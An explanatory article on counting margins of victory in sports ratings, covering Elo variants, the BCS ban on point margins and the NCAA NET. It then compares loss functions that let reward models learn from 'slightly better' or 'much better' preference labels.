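Repeating the calculation for every handicap n gives the whole distribution of possible margins instead of a single forecast. But each rating is based on yes-or-no results, and at extreme handicaps almost every result is no. Moreland and Superdock warn that there are too few blowouts to predict them reliably. The distribution should be most accurate in the middle, where the handicap makes the game even and each result is most informative.

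### Combining results and margins

Analysts can also let the result and the margin adjust a rating separately. The statistician Stephanie Kovalchik, who published a study of Elo with margins in 2020, described a preferred version for tennis in the post *Player Ratings Tables Go Live!* (2019). It is

new rating = old rating + K₁ × (margin − expected margin) + K₂ × (result − expected result).

The expected margin is proportional to the rating difference, and the expected result is the same as in ordinary Elo. A favourite who wins by less than expected gains rating points from the result term (K₂) but can lose more from the margin term (K₁).

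In the simple normal model, the K₂ term would be useless because the margin already shows who won. It can help if players care more about winning than about the size of the win, because some skill then shows up only in close matches. Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work* reports evidence of this from Nate Silver's current NFL model, which gives a small bonus for winning because tens of thousands of past games show a modest effect beyond what the other statistics explain.

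In 2005 David Annis and Bruce Craig proposed a method for ranking college football teams that combines wins and losses with scores. *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* (Feldman and Bomparola, 2025) cites their work as evidence that methods based on scores tend to predict better than those based only on wins.

### Why extreme margins mislead

Every method that uses scores has to account for play after the result is effectively decided. An NFL team with a large lead runs the ball to use up time, and Silver Bulletin notes that its offence becomes less efficient by design while the trailing team gains more yards per play. Basketball coaches send in substitutes. The final margin then partly reflects how good the reserves are, or how hard the leading team was still trying.

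Close games also produce misleading margins. A hockey team that trails by a goal in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with another attacker. Szczecinski points out that if the leading team then scores into the empty net, the margin doubles, but this doesn't show that the team was much better. Late fouls by the trailing team in basketball can have a similar effect, because they stop the clock but give the leading team free throws.

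Clock management and substitutes tend to reduce a large lead, while empty nets and free throws can increase a small one. A statistical adjustment that only reduces large margins therefore corrects only some of the error.

The usual adjustments are caps and logarithms. Feldman and Bomparola's rating for college lacrosse ignores goals beyond a seven-goal margin, a limit they chose by intuition. They mention a root of the margin as an alternative. FiveThirtyEight's logarithm raises the multiplier by 2.08 for a team's first touchdown and extra point, but by only 0.22 for its fifth, when the score is already 28–0.

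How we limit large margins can change which team ranks first. In the three-team example, B's rating depends heavily on its 35-point win over C. If we cap margins at 21 points, B still leads A, 6.0 to 3.3. If we cap them at 10, A leads B, 3.3 to 2.3. A also leads, 1.16 to 0.73, if we use log(margin + 1) in the least-squares equations.

Caps also discard useful information about mismatches. With 14 points of noise, a cap of 21 shrinks the difference between the average margins of a 28-point and a 40-point favourite from 12 points to about 2. For prediction alone, it would make more sense to limit the gap between the margin and the forecast. A 40-point win by a 40-point favourite would then count in full, while the same win in a game forecast to be even would count for less.

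Silver Bulletin's model also tries to correct the cause of the distortion. It raises the offensive statistics of teams that held large leads late in a game. This requires a record of the scoring during each game, whereas a cap needs only the final score.

### What the tests found

Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking rankings*, made the broadest comparison. They built two versions of each of eight rating methods, one using win–loss data and the other using score differences. They applied all 16 versions to 32 NBA seasons, 112 Major League Baseball seasons, 22 college basketball seasons and 56 college football seasons.

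For each season, they used 20-fold cross-validation, dividing the games into 20 groups and predicting each group from ratings fitted to the other 19. This measures how well a rating captures strength within a season. It is easier than real forecasting because the ratings can use games from November to predict one from September.

In both college sports, methods usually predicted better when they used scores than when they used only wins and losses. *Ranking rankings* reports no such general advantage for the NBA or baseball. In college football, least squares and random walkers did significantly better than the other methods. The random-walker method is based on imaginary voters who keep switching their support between teams, usually towards the winner of a game. It ranks teams by how many voters they end up with.

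Wolfson and Koopmeiners compared a Bradley–Terry model, which uses only wins and losses, with least squares on margins. Using margins improved predictions slightly in the NFL and virtually not at all in the NBA. Both models included home advantage. For each season, they fitted the models to a random sample of between 12.5% and 87.5% of the games and predicted the winners of the rest, repeating each draw 100 times. Margins gave no advantage in some of the nine NFL seasons, such as 2004 and 2008, and made predictions slightly worse in one NBA season.

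Even when trained on seven-eighths of the season, neither model predicted more than 58% of baseball games or 60% of hockey games correctly. They rarely did more than two or three percentage points better than always picking the home team. In the NBA, accuracy reached 70%, though home teams won about 60% of games.

Szczecinski's test came closer to real forecasting. Szczecinski set the constants using five seasons, then predicted games in the second halves of the next five, updating the ratings only after each game. In the NFL, the version that recorded only wins, draws and losses predicted 63.8% of results correctly. Using five categories of result based on margin raised this to 65.3%, and using seven, divided at margins of 5 and 10 points, raised it to 66.6%. The total gain is 18 more correct predictions in 640 games, so part of it could be luck.

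In the English Premier League, the top division of English soccer, accuracy fell slightly with seven categories, from 54.4% to 53.9%, but the probabilities improved. Szczecinski also measured the logarithmic score, which is lower when a forecast gave more probability to what happened. This score fell from 0.974 to 0.968 in the Premier League and from 0.630 to 0.622 in the NFL.

The two measures can disagree because accuracy depends only on which result a model gives the highest probability. Changing a team's predicted chance of winning from 60% to 75% does not affect accuracy, even if 75% is much closer to the truth. Wolfson and Koopmeiners measured only accuracy, so their NBA results do not rule out that margins gave better probabilities.

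Tennis has several possible margins, such as the difference in sets, games or points won. Kovalchik tested five of them on men's professional matches from 2016 to 2018. Four improved on ordinary Elo in log-loss, which is the same kind of measure as Szczecinski's logarithmic score. The exception was the difference in sets. It adds little information beyond who won, so combining it with the result counted nearly the same information twice and made the forecasts overconfident. The difference in games did well at every level, but margins helped mainly at the larger tournaments.

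Another tennis method, which Angelini and colleagues published in 2022, scales each Elo update by the winner's share of the scoreline. *A Unified Server Quality Metric for Tennis* (2026) reports that this method also outperformed standard Elo in a test on more than 60,000 men's and women's matches.

### Season length, scoring and mismatches

Short seasons should favour margins, because a rating based on few results has the most left to learn. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) likewise notes that wins and losses measure strength poorly in small samples. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that team strengths in a league have a standard deviation of 6 points, that each game adds 14 points of noise, and that a score is worth 1.7 results, as it is for a 7-point favourite. Suppose also that we already know the strengths of a team's past opponents. The chance of picking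 the winner of a new game is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and the actual margin.

| Past games per team | Winners picked using wins | Winners picked using point margins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 62.2% | 63.7% |
| 16 | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| 82 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| 162 | 66.8% | 67.0% |

Someone who knew every team's strength exactly would pick only 67.3% of the winners. After 16 games, the length of an NFL season in Wolfson and Koopmeiners' data, margins raise the share of winners picked by a little over one percentage point. That is about three more correct picks in a season of 256 games, which fits the modest and irregular gain they found. After 82 games, the length of an NBA season, the gain is 0.4 percentage points and would be very hard to detect.

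But season length cannot fully explain the NBA result. The smallest NBA training sets had about 10 games per team, and the calculation predicts a gain of about 1.5 points at that size. Wolfson and Koopmeiners mention no such early advantage. They also found the NBA the most predictable of the four leagues, so its games were not all close contests in which knowing the winner is nearly as informative as knowing the score. Late fouls and substitutes may make NBA margins unusually noisy, though none of these tests isolates their effect.

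How useful margins are depends on the difference in strength between the teams compared with the noise, not on the scoring rate itself. According to Feldman, the two teams in a top-division men's college basketball game score about 150 points in total, with an average margin of 12 to 16. A top-division college football game has 53 points but an average margin of 19.

Low scoring has a more indirect effect because it produces draws. In Szczecinski's soccer data, 25.6% of games were drawn, compared with 0.1% in the NFL. A draw shows that the two teams performed about equally well, so recording draws captures some of the information in the margin. For equal teams and normal noise, a record of wins, draws and losses with a 25.6% draw rate keeps 77% of the information in the exact margin, compared with 64% for wins and losses alone. Goal differences can therefore add less in soccer than point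 margins can in American football, which may be one reason extra categories helped more in the NFL.

Margins most likely help more in college sports because opponents are more often mismatched. If all teams were equal and chance alone moved the margin with a standard deviation of 14 points, as in the NFL, the average margin would be about 11 points. For the average to reach 19, as in college football, the differences in strength between opponents would need a standard deviation of about 19 points. Many games would then be so one-sided that the result was hardly in doubt, and one score would give as much information as several win–loss results. The same applies to men's college basketball, where chance alone, with a standard deviation of 11 points, would produce an average margin of about 9 points instead of 12 to 16.

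College teams also play only a small fraction of their possible opponents. Feldman counts 136 teams in the top division of college football, each with 12 or 13 games, and 365 in men's basketball, each with 31 or 32. Analysts must often use a chain of other teams to compare two that have never met, and margins reduce the error in each link.

International soccer also combines short schedules with unequal opponents. *Tournament design* (2024), a review of research on sports competitions, cites a study by Szczecinski and Roatis which found that the official ranking of national teams could predict games considerably better if it accounted for home advantage and weighted games by goal difference. The improvement is therefore only partly due to margin.

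*Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), a survey of two journals, found that more than 30% of their papers on team ranking analyse American football. That sport has short seasons, few draws and, at college level, many mismatches, so readers who generalise from this literature will tend to overestimate how much margins add to wins for prediction in other sports.

Forecasters with more detailed data rely less on the final score. Silver Bulletin ranks points scored and allowed in the middle of its list of NFL predictors, below yards per play, completed passes, first downs and sacks. Turnovers and penalties can decide a game, but they are less useful for predicting the next one because they are more random. Silver Bulletin also thought the final score of the 2025 Super Bowl, which the Philadelphia Eagles won 40–22, understated how thoroughly they had outplayed their opponents.

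## What happened when margins counted towards a prize?

From 1998 to 2013, the Bowl Championship Series (BCS) chose the two college football teams that would play for the national title, since the sport's top division had no playoff. It combined polls of journalists and coaches with several computer ratings, some of which used point margins. A team that won by 40 points instead of 20 could therefore improve its chance of playing for the championship. Because teams knew this during the season, the BCS ratings could change how they played, unlike ratings a statistician calculates after the season.

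### How the BCS banned point margins

Critics complained that this encouraged teams to run up the score, or keep scoring against an opponent who is already beaten. The BCS first tried to weaken the effect. In 2001, according to Feldman and Bomparola, it told the raters to leave margins out or cap them at 21 points per game. The New York Times reported that the BCS had dropped the newspaper's own rating before that season because the Times would not change its formula, which already scaled back runaway wins. Richard Billingsley, whose rating stayed in, had once based 40% of a team's rating on margins. He cut that to 20%, then to 5%, then to zero.

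In the 2001 season, four of the eight remaining ratings used margins. Those four ranked Oregon, which had won about half a dozen games by less than a touchdown, between sixth and eighth. The other four ranked it second or third. Oregon was second in both polls but finished fourth in the BCS standings. Nebraska, which had beaten six opponents by at least 28 points each, played Miami for the title instead.

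On 25 June 2002 the BCS banned margins from the ratings altogether. Rosenblatt (2002), in *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula*, an Associated Press report, wrote that there was a good chance Oregon would have taken Nebraska's place under the new rule. Herman Matthews and David Rothman refused to remove margins from their ratings, so both left the BCS. The Times's rating returned after a year's absence.

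Jeff Sagarin, whose ratings appeared in *USA Today*, kept using scores in his main rating. For the BCS he "just invented another column," as he recalled in Sports Illustrated's *The Computer Poll Uprising*, and calculated it from wins and losses alone.

The BCS had no good way to enforce the ban, because most raters kept their formulas secret. Eleven years later, Sagarin renamed the column and added a new win–loss rating that gave very different results. CBS Sports suspected that the old column had used scores all along. Sagarin denied it, and nobody could check without the formula.

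### Sportsmanship against information

The organisers objected to margins on grounds of sportsmanship and never claimed that scores were uninformative. Bill Hancock, the BCS's executive director, told reporters in 2010 that for the conference commissioners "the price was too high in terms of sportsmanship". Mike Tranghese, who coordinated the BCS in 2002, said that coaches and athletic directors also did not want margins in the ratings.

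Jeff Anderson, who ran one of the margin-free ratings, thought any allowance for the score should be left to the polls. A voter who watched a one-sided game knows that two late touchdowns made it look close, but the formula has only the final score. Sagarin was impatient with this argument. When Tranghese said that a computer could not get at the nuances of a score, Sagarin asked what the nuances of 59–3 were.

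Sagarin mainly complained that the BCS was discarding information, and discarding it hurt some teams more than others. The Associated Press's *Throw Out The Scores?* compared Auburn and Boise State, two contenders in the 2010 season. Auburn had won several close games in a strong conference, while Boise State had mostly beaten weak opponents by large margins.

| Sagarin's rating | Auburn's rank | Boise State's rank |
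|---|---|---|
| Without scores | 1 | 13 |
| With scores | 15 | 5 |
| Both combined | 6 | 7 |

A strong team with a weak schedule cannot show its strength through wins alone, because a 28-point favourite and a 40-point favourite both win nearly every game. Sagarin said that without scores a team like Boise State could not rise past a certain point, even if it never lost.

Kenneth Massey, whose own method was built on margins, disagreed that the ban was unfair to such teams. He accepted that a fuller rating would include scores. But the BCS wanted the teams that most deserved to play for the title, and he thought a win–loss rating was a little closer to the real goal of sport.

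Hal Stern, who had measured the 14 points of noise in professional football, called on raters to leave the BCS in *In Favor of A Quantitative Boycott of the Bowl Championship Series* (Stern, 2006). He objected that raters could not use the score or the site of the game, and had not been told what their ratings were supposed to measure. He wrote that wins should count for more than scores in a rating that rewards performance, but that scores would be useful for predicting future games. He also thought the ratings served mainly to make the polls look scientific. Journalists ridiculed the ratings when they disagreed with the polls and treated them as confirmation when they agreed.

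Stern's larger aim was a playoff, which he believed the BCS was keeping from the fans. Writing in Slate, the baseball statistician Bill James also called for a boycott, but for a different reason. James thought it reasonable for coaches to want a system that emphasised winning, but irrational to make the ratings treat a 56–7 win the same as a 20–17 win. He also noticed that the BCS changed the formula whenever the ratings differed from the polls, as it did after 2000 and 2003. The ban was officially meant to stop teams from running up scores, but it fits that pattern because it came just after the ratings had kept the pollsters' second choice out of the title game.

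### Did teams run up the score?

The evidence that coaches ran up scores to impress the raters is thin and mostly anecdotal. Some of the best-known examples come from 2008, six years after the computer ratings stopped using scores. The Sports Economist's *College Coaches Running up the Score* quotes an ESPN column on Oklahoma, which scored 45 fourth-quarter points in two games and was still throwing towards the end zone with a 34-point lead and less than four minutes left. Florida kicked a field goal with 25 seconds left to beat Miami 26–3 instead of 23–3 and then gained points in both polls, though it might well have gained them without the field goal.

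If these teams were trying to impress anyone, it was the voters. Roy Kramer, a conference commissioner who helped create the BCS, said in 2001 that running up the score probably affected the polls more than the computer rankings. The ban did not cover the polls, which made up two-thirds of the BCS formula by 2010. Coaches also had money at stake. In 2006 Florida's coach stood to earn a $50,000 bonus for reaching the title game and another $100,000 for winning it.

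The main study of whether voters rewarded big wins suggests that they hardly did. Logan (2010), in *Econometric tests of American college football's conventional wisdom*, used 25 years of the Associated Press media poll to test whether teams moved up further after winning by more, and found that the benefit of a large margin was negligible. The voters in that poll were journalists, and coaches voting in their own poll may have behaved differently. The economist Matthew Kotchen found that coaches favoured teams whose success would bring money to their own schools.

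Even without any reward, coaches could run up scores if they believed that voters were watching. Oklahoma's Bob Stoops did believe it, and admitted that he had tried to hold down the score at the end of a loss to Missouri so that voters would not see a more lopsided result. Limiting a loss for this reason can distort the margin as much as running up the score.

None of this shows how often teams changed their play because of the computer ratings. A good test would compare late scoring in one-sided games before and after June 2002, preferably with a league that had no such ratings as a control. But the 2001 limit and the continuing influence of the polls would still make the results harder to interpret.

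### An own goal in Barbados

Cause and effect are much clearer in a January 1994 soccer match between Barbados and Grenada, who were in a three-team qualifying group for the Caribbean Cup. Goal difference separated teams that were level on points, and Barbados had to win by at least two goals to go through. Otherwise, Grenada would. The organisers had also ruled that no match could end in a draw, and that a goal in sudden-death extra time would count as two.

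Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. With a few minutes left, the Barbados players decided they were more likely to score in extra time than in what remained of normal time, so they deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2. Grenada would now qualify by either winning or losing 3–2, so Barbados spent the last minutes defending both goals. It then scored in extra time, won 4–2 and qualified.

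The double-value goal was much of the reason it made sense for Barbados to give away a goal and reach extra time. Barbados then needed only one more goal, where ordinary rules would have required two. But goal difference created the underlying problem, since it left Barbados with nothing to gain from protecting a 2–1 lead. A margin rule can thus make players do something quite different from scoring as many goals as possible, and the people who write the rule may not foresee what.

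### Limiting the reward for a big win

A cap is the simplest compromise between banning margins and counting them in full. Points beyond the cap earn nothing, so a team that has reached it has no reason to keep scoring, though a team just short of it still does. Feldman says the cap is hard to choose because one set too low makes the rating little more than a win–loss rating, while one set too high adds little information and still encourages unsporting play.

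Feldman's figures for average margins in the 2025–26 academic year give a rough idea of how often three caps would apply. The last column assumes that margins follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Sport | Cap | Average margin | Games beyond the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| College football (BCS, 2001) | 21 points | 19 points | 38% |
| Men's college basketball (2018) | 10 points | 12–16 points | 51–62% |
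| Men's college lacrosse (proposed in 2025) | 7 goals | 6 goals | 35% |

These are mostly mismatches, where we learn least about the difference between the teams from knowing only who won. The stronger team also has the most freedom to choose the final score in these games, so any cap that removes that freedom loses information too.

The basketball cap had a more basic flaw, because it covered only part of the rating. In 2018 the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most US college sport, introduced the NET rating to help a committee choose teams for its men's championship tournament. The previous rating had ignored scores. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the NET counted margins only up to 10 points per game, but it also included an uncapped measure called net efficiency, which is the points a team scores per possession minus the points it allows per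 possession.

Two basketball teams have almost the same number of possessions in a game, so net efficiency is approximately the margin divided by that number. With 70 possessions each, a 10-point win gives a net efficiency of 0.14 and a 30-point win gives 0.43. The net efficiency component therefore still included the 20 points that the cap excluded.

Coaches noticed within months that margins counted. Sports Illustrated's *How Efficiency Margin Is Impacting Team Résumés Under the NCAA's NET Rankings* (2019) reports that Will Wade of Louisiana State thanked Alabama for dribbling out its last possession in a nine-point loss, and said his team wanted to "pour it on" to protect its efficiency numbers. The original NET did not adjust efficiency for opponent quality. North Carolina State, which had easily beaten a string of very weak teams, ranked 26th in the NET and 112th under the old rating.

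In May 2020 the NCAA removed the capped margin and two measures of winning percentage from the NET. Associated Press (2020) reported that from the 2020–21 season the NET would have only two components, a measure of results against good opponents and a net efficiency adjusted for opponent and location, which kept an uncapped margin in the ranking.

Running up the score should raise a team's NET rating, unless the unpublished formula has some limit of its own. The NCAA's official explanation, *How do NET rankings work in NCAA tournament selection?* (McGuire, 2025), calls this idea a misconception, because the NET measures efficiency and not scoring margin. Efficiency does remove the effect of pace, so a team gains nothing by simply playing faster, but a basket in the last minute of a 25-point win still raises points per possession.

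The adjustment for opponents should make easy schedules less useful, since the formula predicts a big win over a weak team. Clemson's coach, Brad Brownell, doubts that the adjustment is enough. In On3's *Clemson coach Brad Brownell frustrated Big 12 was able to 'manipulate' NET*, he complains that Big 12 schools scheduled weak opponents to raise their efficiency. Brownell had a stake in the matter, since forecasters expected the Big 12 to send nine teams to the tournament and his own conference only five.

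Besides the seven-goal cap, Feldman and Bomparola's lacrosse proposal has another limit on the incentive to score extra goals. It compares every pair of teams first by their head-to-head record, then by their records against common opponents, and uses the margin-based rating only if neither separates them. In past seasons, the first two steps would have settled about 59% of comparisons, so extra goals could have affected only the other 41%.

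### Ratings that predict and ratings that reward

Much of the BCS dispute came from using one number both to predict future games and to judge what teams had achieved. Feldman treats these as separate tasks, along with selecting teams for a championship and seeding them, which means placing the chosen teams in the tournament bracket. Later results can be used to test predictions, but they can't show whether a team deserved its place, because that depends on what the organisers mean to reward.

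The three football teams from the least-squares example show why a margin can belong in a rating used for forecasting but not in one that awards a title. B's 35-point win over C is useful evidence for forecasting B's rematch with A. But if the same rating decided the title, B would finish ahead of A whenever it beat C by more than 13 points, even though A had beaten both teams. A's title would depend on how hard B kept playing at the end of a game that didn't involve A.

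Anderson made a similar point about professional sport, where nobody proposes to award titles by total points. In the 1960 World Series, the New York Yankees scored about twice as many runs as the Pittsburgh Pirates but lost four games to three. The run totals would still have been useful for predicting the result of an eighth game.

Incentives provide a separate reason, and it applies even if we think that big wins deserve some credit. When a prize depends on the margin,

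margin = difference in strength + extra points from running up the score + noise.

Averaging over more games reduces the noise but doesn't remove the extra points a team gets by running up the score. A team that adds 7 points to every win by leaving its best players on the field will look 7 points too good after 12 games or 1,200. If every team did this, the order of the teams would barely change. It distorts the ratings because some coaches will do it and others will not.

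A private forecast gives teams no reason to run up the score, so its author can use margins freely. Billingsley kept a version of his rating with margins after the ban and estimated that they improved predictive accuracy by 2 to 3%, about as much as they do in professional football. Anyone choosing a champion has to weigh that small gain against the chance that teams might run up the score once margins count.

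One answer is to keep separate ratings, as Sagarin did. The NCAA's men's basketball committee now receives three ratings based on results, three built to predict games, and the NET. According to Feldman, it relies more on the results-based ratings when it selects teams and more on the predictive ones when it seeds them. Teams can still improve their seed by running up the score, but a team that has earned its place by winning is less likely to lose it because a rival won by more.

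When the four-team playoff replaced the BCS in 2014, college football's conference commissioners dropped the computer ratings and had a committee choose the teams. The committee's members could see every score. In Grantland's *College Football's War on Math*, Stern said the ratings had been "set up as a fall guy" because people noticed them only when something went wrong.

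## How can a reward model be trained on "how much better"?

A football rating system can compare the actual margin with the expected one because both are in points. "Much better" has no unit, so a developer has to decide what the label implies about the reward gap before using it in training. Developers have done this in several ways, each of which changes the training loss differently.

### One pair, two labels

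In the dripping tap example, the reward model partway through training scores answer B one unit above answer A, which amounts to predicting that 73% of people would choose B. What difference does it make to the next training step whether the rater ticked "B is slightly better" or "B is much better"?

Training moves the gap in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves it further where the loss is steeper. We call the negative slope of the loss the label's "pull", which widens the gap when positive and narrows it when negative. Under the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the pull is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.27 here for both labels.

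For Llama 2, Meta's developers subtracted a loss margin m that depends on the label:

loss = −log σ(gap − m).

The pull rises to 0.50 with m = 1 for "slightly better" and to 0.88 with m = 3 for "much better". It shrinks once the gap passes m but never reaches zero.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm:

loss = −m × log σ(gap).

This scaled loss has the same effect as putting three copies of every "much better" pair and one copy of every "slightly better" pair into the training data.

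A soft label replaces the rater's choice with a probability p that B is the better answer:

loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap).

Training adjusts the reward gap in proportion to p − σ(gap), so the adjustment is zero when the model's predicted probability, σ(gap), equals the target p. Afsharrad and colleagues, who trace the method to Apple's 2024 models, give 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "significantly better" as possible values of p.

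Afsharrad and colleagues themselves use an ordered logit model. In this model a rater perceives the reward gap plus some logistic noise, and thresholds divide the scale of perceived differences into bands, one for each label. The probability of a label is

P(label) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap),

and the loss is −log P(label). Suppose the thresholds in B's favour are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with matching ones on A's side. "Slightly better" then covers perceived differences from 0.5 to 1.5, and "much better" covers everything above 2.5. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as a tie.

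| Method | Loss for "slightly better" | Pull | Loss for "much better" | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Loss margin of 1 or 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Scaled by 1 or 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft label of 75% or 95% | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Ordered logit | 1.41 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The losses can't be compared between rows, although the pulls can. An ordered logit model has a higher loss partly because it has to predict one of seven labels instead of one of two. With a soft label of 75%, the loss can't fall below 0.56 whatever the gap, so it is higher for "slightly better" even though there is almost nothing left to correct.

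Wang and colleagues object to the loss margin because it gives a loss of 2.13 to a pair that the model has already ranked correctly. They worry that this could drive training away from correct predictions. The loss on that pair only pushes its score gap wider in the right direction, so any harm has to come through other pairs, whose scores also change because all pairs share the same model weights.

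The methods disagree more when the gap is already large. At a gap of 4, a "slightly better" label still has a small positive pull under the plain loss, the scaled loss and the loss margin, so it widens the gap. The pull is −0.23 under a soft label and −0.89 under the ordered logit model, so with these methods the same label narrows the gap.

### Size, weight or confidence

A loss margin and an ordered logit model both use the label as information about the size of the gap. They give the same loss for the strongest label, "much better", because it has no upper threshold. Its probability under the ordered logit model is σ(gap − 2.5), which corresponds to a loss margin of 2.5. They differ on weaker labels such as "slightly better". A loss margin of 1 treats that label as "at least 1 better", with no upper limit, while the ordered logit model also penalizes gaps that are too large for it.

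Khorasani and colleagues make the same point in terms of probability, where σ(gap − m) is the chance that the perceived difference exceeds m. With a gap of 1 and a loss margin of 1, that chance is 50% in B's favour and 12% in A's. The remaining 38% is not assigned to any label, so the formula does not fully model which labels raters choose.

Soft labels represent strength of preference as confidence about which answer is better. If a rater marks B "slightly better", the label might leave a one-in-four chance that B is not the better answer. The 75% definition that Liu and colleagues propose for raters' instructions uses the same interpretation.

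The scaled loss falls between the two because it uses the strength of a preference to weight each comparison, but not to set a target for the gap between rewards. Wang and colleagues justify the weight on the grounds that the model should learn more from answers that differ greatly, and that raters make more mistakes about slight preferences than about strong ones. Discarding weak labels is an extreme version of the same idea. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's developers did this for Llama 3 by merging the two strongest of four preference labels and dropping the rest. This is equivalent to a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

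The size of a preference and confidence in its direction usually go together, but not always. Suppose answer B is identical to answer A except that it corrects a spelling mistake. Everyone will agree that B is better, but only slightly. Now suppose A and B are poems in different styles. Four people in five may find B much better, while the fifth finds A much better.

The next table shows the lead for B that minimises the average loss over several raters' labels, if nothing else constrains the gap. It uses the same settings as before.

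| Method | Five raters: "B slightly better" | Four raters: "B much better"; one: "A much better" | One rater: "B much better"; three: "A slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | no limit | 1.39 | −1.10 |
| Loss margin | no limit | 4.10 | −1.71 |
| Scaled | no limit | 1.39 | 0 |
| Soft label | 1.10 | 1.21 | −0.30 |
| Ordered logit | 1.00 | 3.60 | −0.31 |

In the spelling mistake example, the plain loss widens the gap without limit because B always wins. A loss margin and a scaled loss do the same, so neither can express "certainly better, but only a little", whereas the ordered logit model can. A soft label also keeps the gap small, but it wrongly implies that a quarter of people would prefer the misspelt answer.

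For the poems, the plain loss gives the gap that predicts an 80% vote. A loss margin of 3 increases the gap to 4.10, which predicts a 98% vote. The ordered logit model gives a gap nearly as large. Because its amount of noise is fixed, it cannot assign a reasonable probability to both "B much better" and "A much better" for the same pair, so the best fit is a large gap in favor of the majority's choice. If the developer wants gaps that predict votes, both methods are worse here than ignoring the labels.

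In the last column, one strong preference opposes three weak ones. The scaled loss makes them cancel exactly, whereas a loss margin gives A a larger lead than the plain loss does. Under a loss margin, the pull of a single label never exceeds 1, however large m is, so a rater with a strong preference has hardly more influence against raters who disagree. The loss margin instead widens gaps, including those for weak labels.

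*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of a random sample of comparisons, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. On such prompts, a "much better" rating may reflect one grader's strong taste and be a poor guide to what another would choose.

Khorasani and colleagues checked whether strength predicts agreement in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data. They set aside one rater at a time and looked at comparisons where all the remaining raters preferred the same answer. When those raters' average strength was at most 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 3, the rater set aside agreed with them 96% of the time. When it was higher, that rater agreed in all 3,929 cases. Strong labels therefore go with more reliable directions. Agreement on weak labels was far above 75%, but 96% is too high as a general estimate because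 the test left out comparisons on which the remaining raters disagreed. The result fits either interpretation, because a larger gap and less noise both produce more agreement.

Data cleaning can further mix size and confidence. HelpSteer2 raters had to prefer one answer unless both were too bad to compare. Wang and colleagues then took the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. If five raters split four to one over the poems, the dataset would record "much better" and omit the dissent. If two raters ticked "A slightly better" and one ticked "B slightly better", it would record a zero. Wang and colleagues dropped the zeros, which made up 22% of the data. Afsharrad and colleagues kept them as the middle category, so the ordered logit model treats the answers as nearly equal when the raters had actually disagreed about which was better.

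Some developers use both interpretations at once. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) applies soft labels to ambiguous pairs and a varying loss margin to all pairs, because soft labels alone did not help the reward model distinguish similar answers.

### Why 3, 2 and 1?

Using the values 3, 2 and 1 treats the step from "slightly better" to "better" as equal to the step from "better" to "much better", although raters never said the steps were equal. Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because the raters also separately scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The scores were one point apart in 58% of the "slightly better" pairs and three or four points apart in 93% of the "much better" pairs. A ratio of three to one is therefore not absurd, assuming the points on the helpfulness scale are evenly spaced.

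For a loss margin, the overall size of the numbers is as arbitrary as their spacing. Meta's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and also a set one-third as large. "Significantly better" therefore meant a gap of at least 3 in one training run, which corresponds to a predicted vote of at least 95%, and a gap of at least 1 in another, which corresponds to at least 73%. The scaled loss is less sensitive to this choice, because doubling all its weights has much the same effect as taking larger training steps, whereas doubling all the loss margins changes the gaps that training aims for.

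Soft labels have the same problem. The highest soft label in Afsharrad and colleagues' example is 95%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94. On the five-point scale that Liu and colleagues use, the strongest label counts as 100%, so the corresponding gap has no limit. Afsharrad and colleagues add that a developer has to choose all these values again whenever the number or wording of the labels changes.

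If training could adjust the loss margin m freely, m would sink to minus infinity, because −log σ(gap − m) always falls when m falls. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a loss margin for every pair during training and needs a penalty to prevent this collapse. Instead of using strength labels, the method gives a larger loss margin to pairs with a wide reward gap, which it treats as clear cases, than to ambiguous ones.

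They also prove that a small change in the loss margin is approximately equivalent to a soft label, which would make the size and confidence interpretations almost interchangeable. However, the proof equates only the values of the two losses, and losses with the same value can have very different gradients. At a gap of 1, a soft label of 75% and a loss margin of 0.72 both give a loss of 0.56, but the size of the gradient with respect to the gap is 0.02 for the soft label and 0.43 for the loss margin.

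### Learning the thresholds

An ordered logit model can learn its thresholds because the probabilities of all the labels must sum to 1. Suppose the reward model gives a gap of 2 to a pair that the rater called "slightly better". With thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of that label is 20%. Training can raise it by narrowing the gap or by moving the upper threshold. Moving the upper threshold to 2.5 would raise the probability to 44%, but it would also shrink the band for "better" and make that label less probable for other pairs. The threshold settles where the gains and losses balance over the whole dataset.

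Afsharrad and colleagues train the thresholds and the reward model together. They set each threshold to the previous one plus the exponential of a free number. The exponential is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order. On 448 pairs not used in training, joint training predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the best of three models whose thresholds were fitted after the reward model was trained.

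The method has an odd side effect. If the reward model places every training pair in its correct band, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number lowers the loss without changing a single predicted label. Take the pair with a gap of 1 in the band from 0.5 to 1.5:

| Multiplier | Gap | Band for "slightly better" | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24% | 1.41 |
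| 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 46% | 0.77 |
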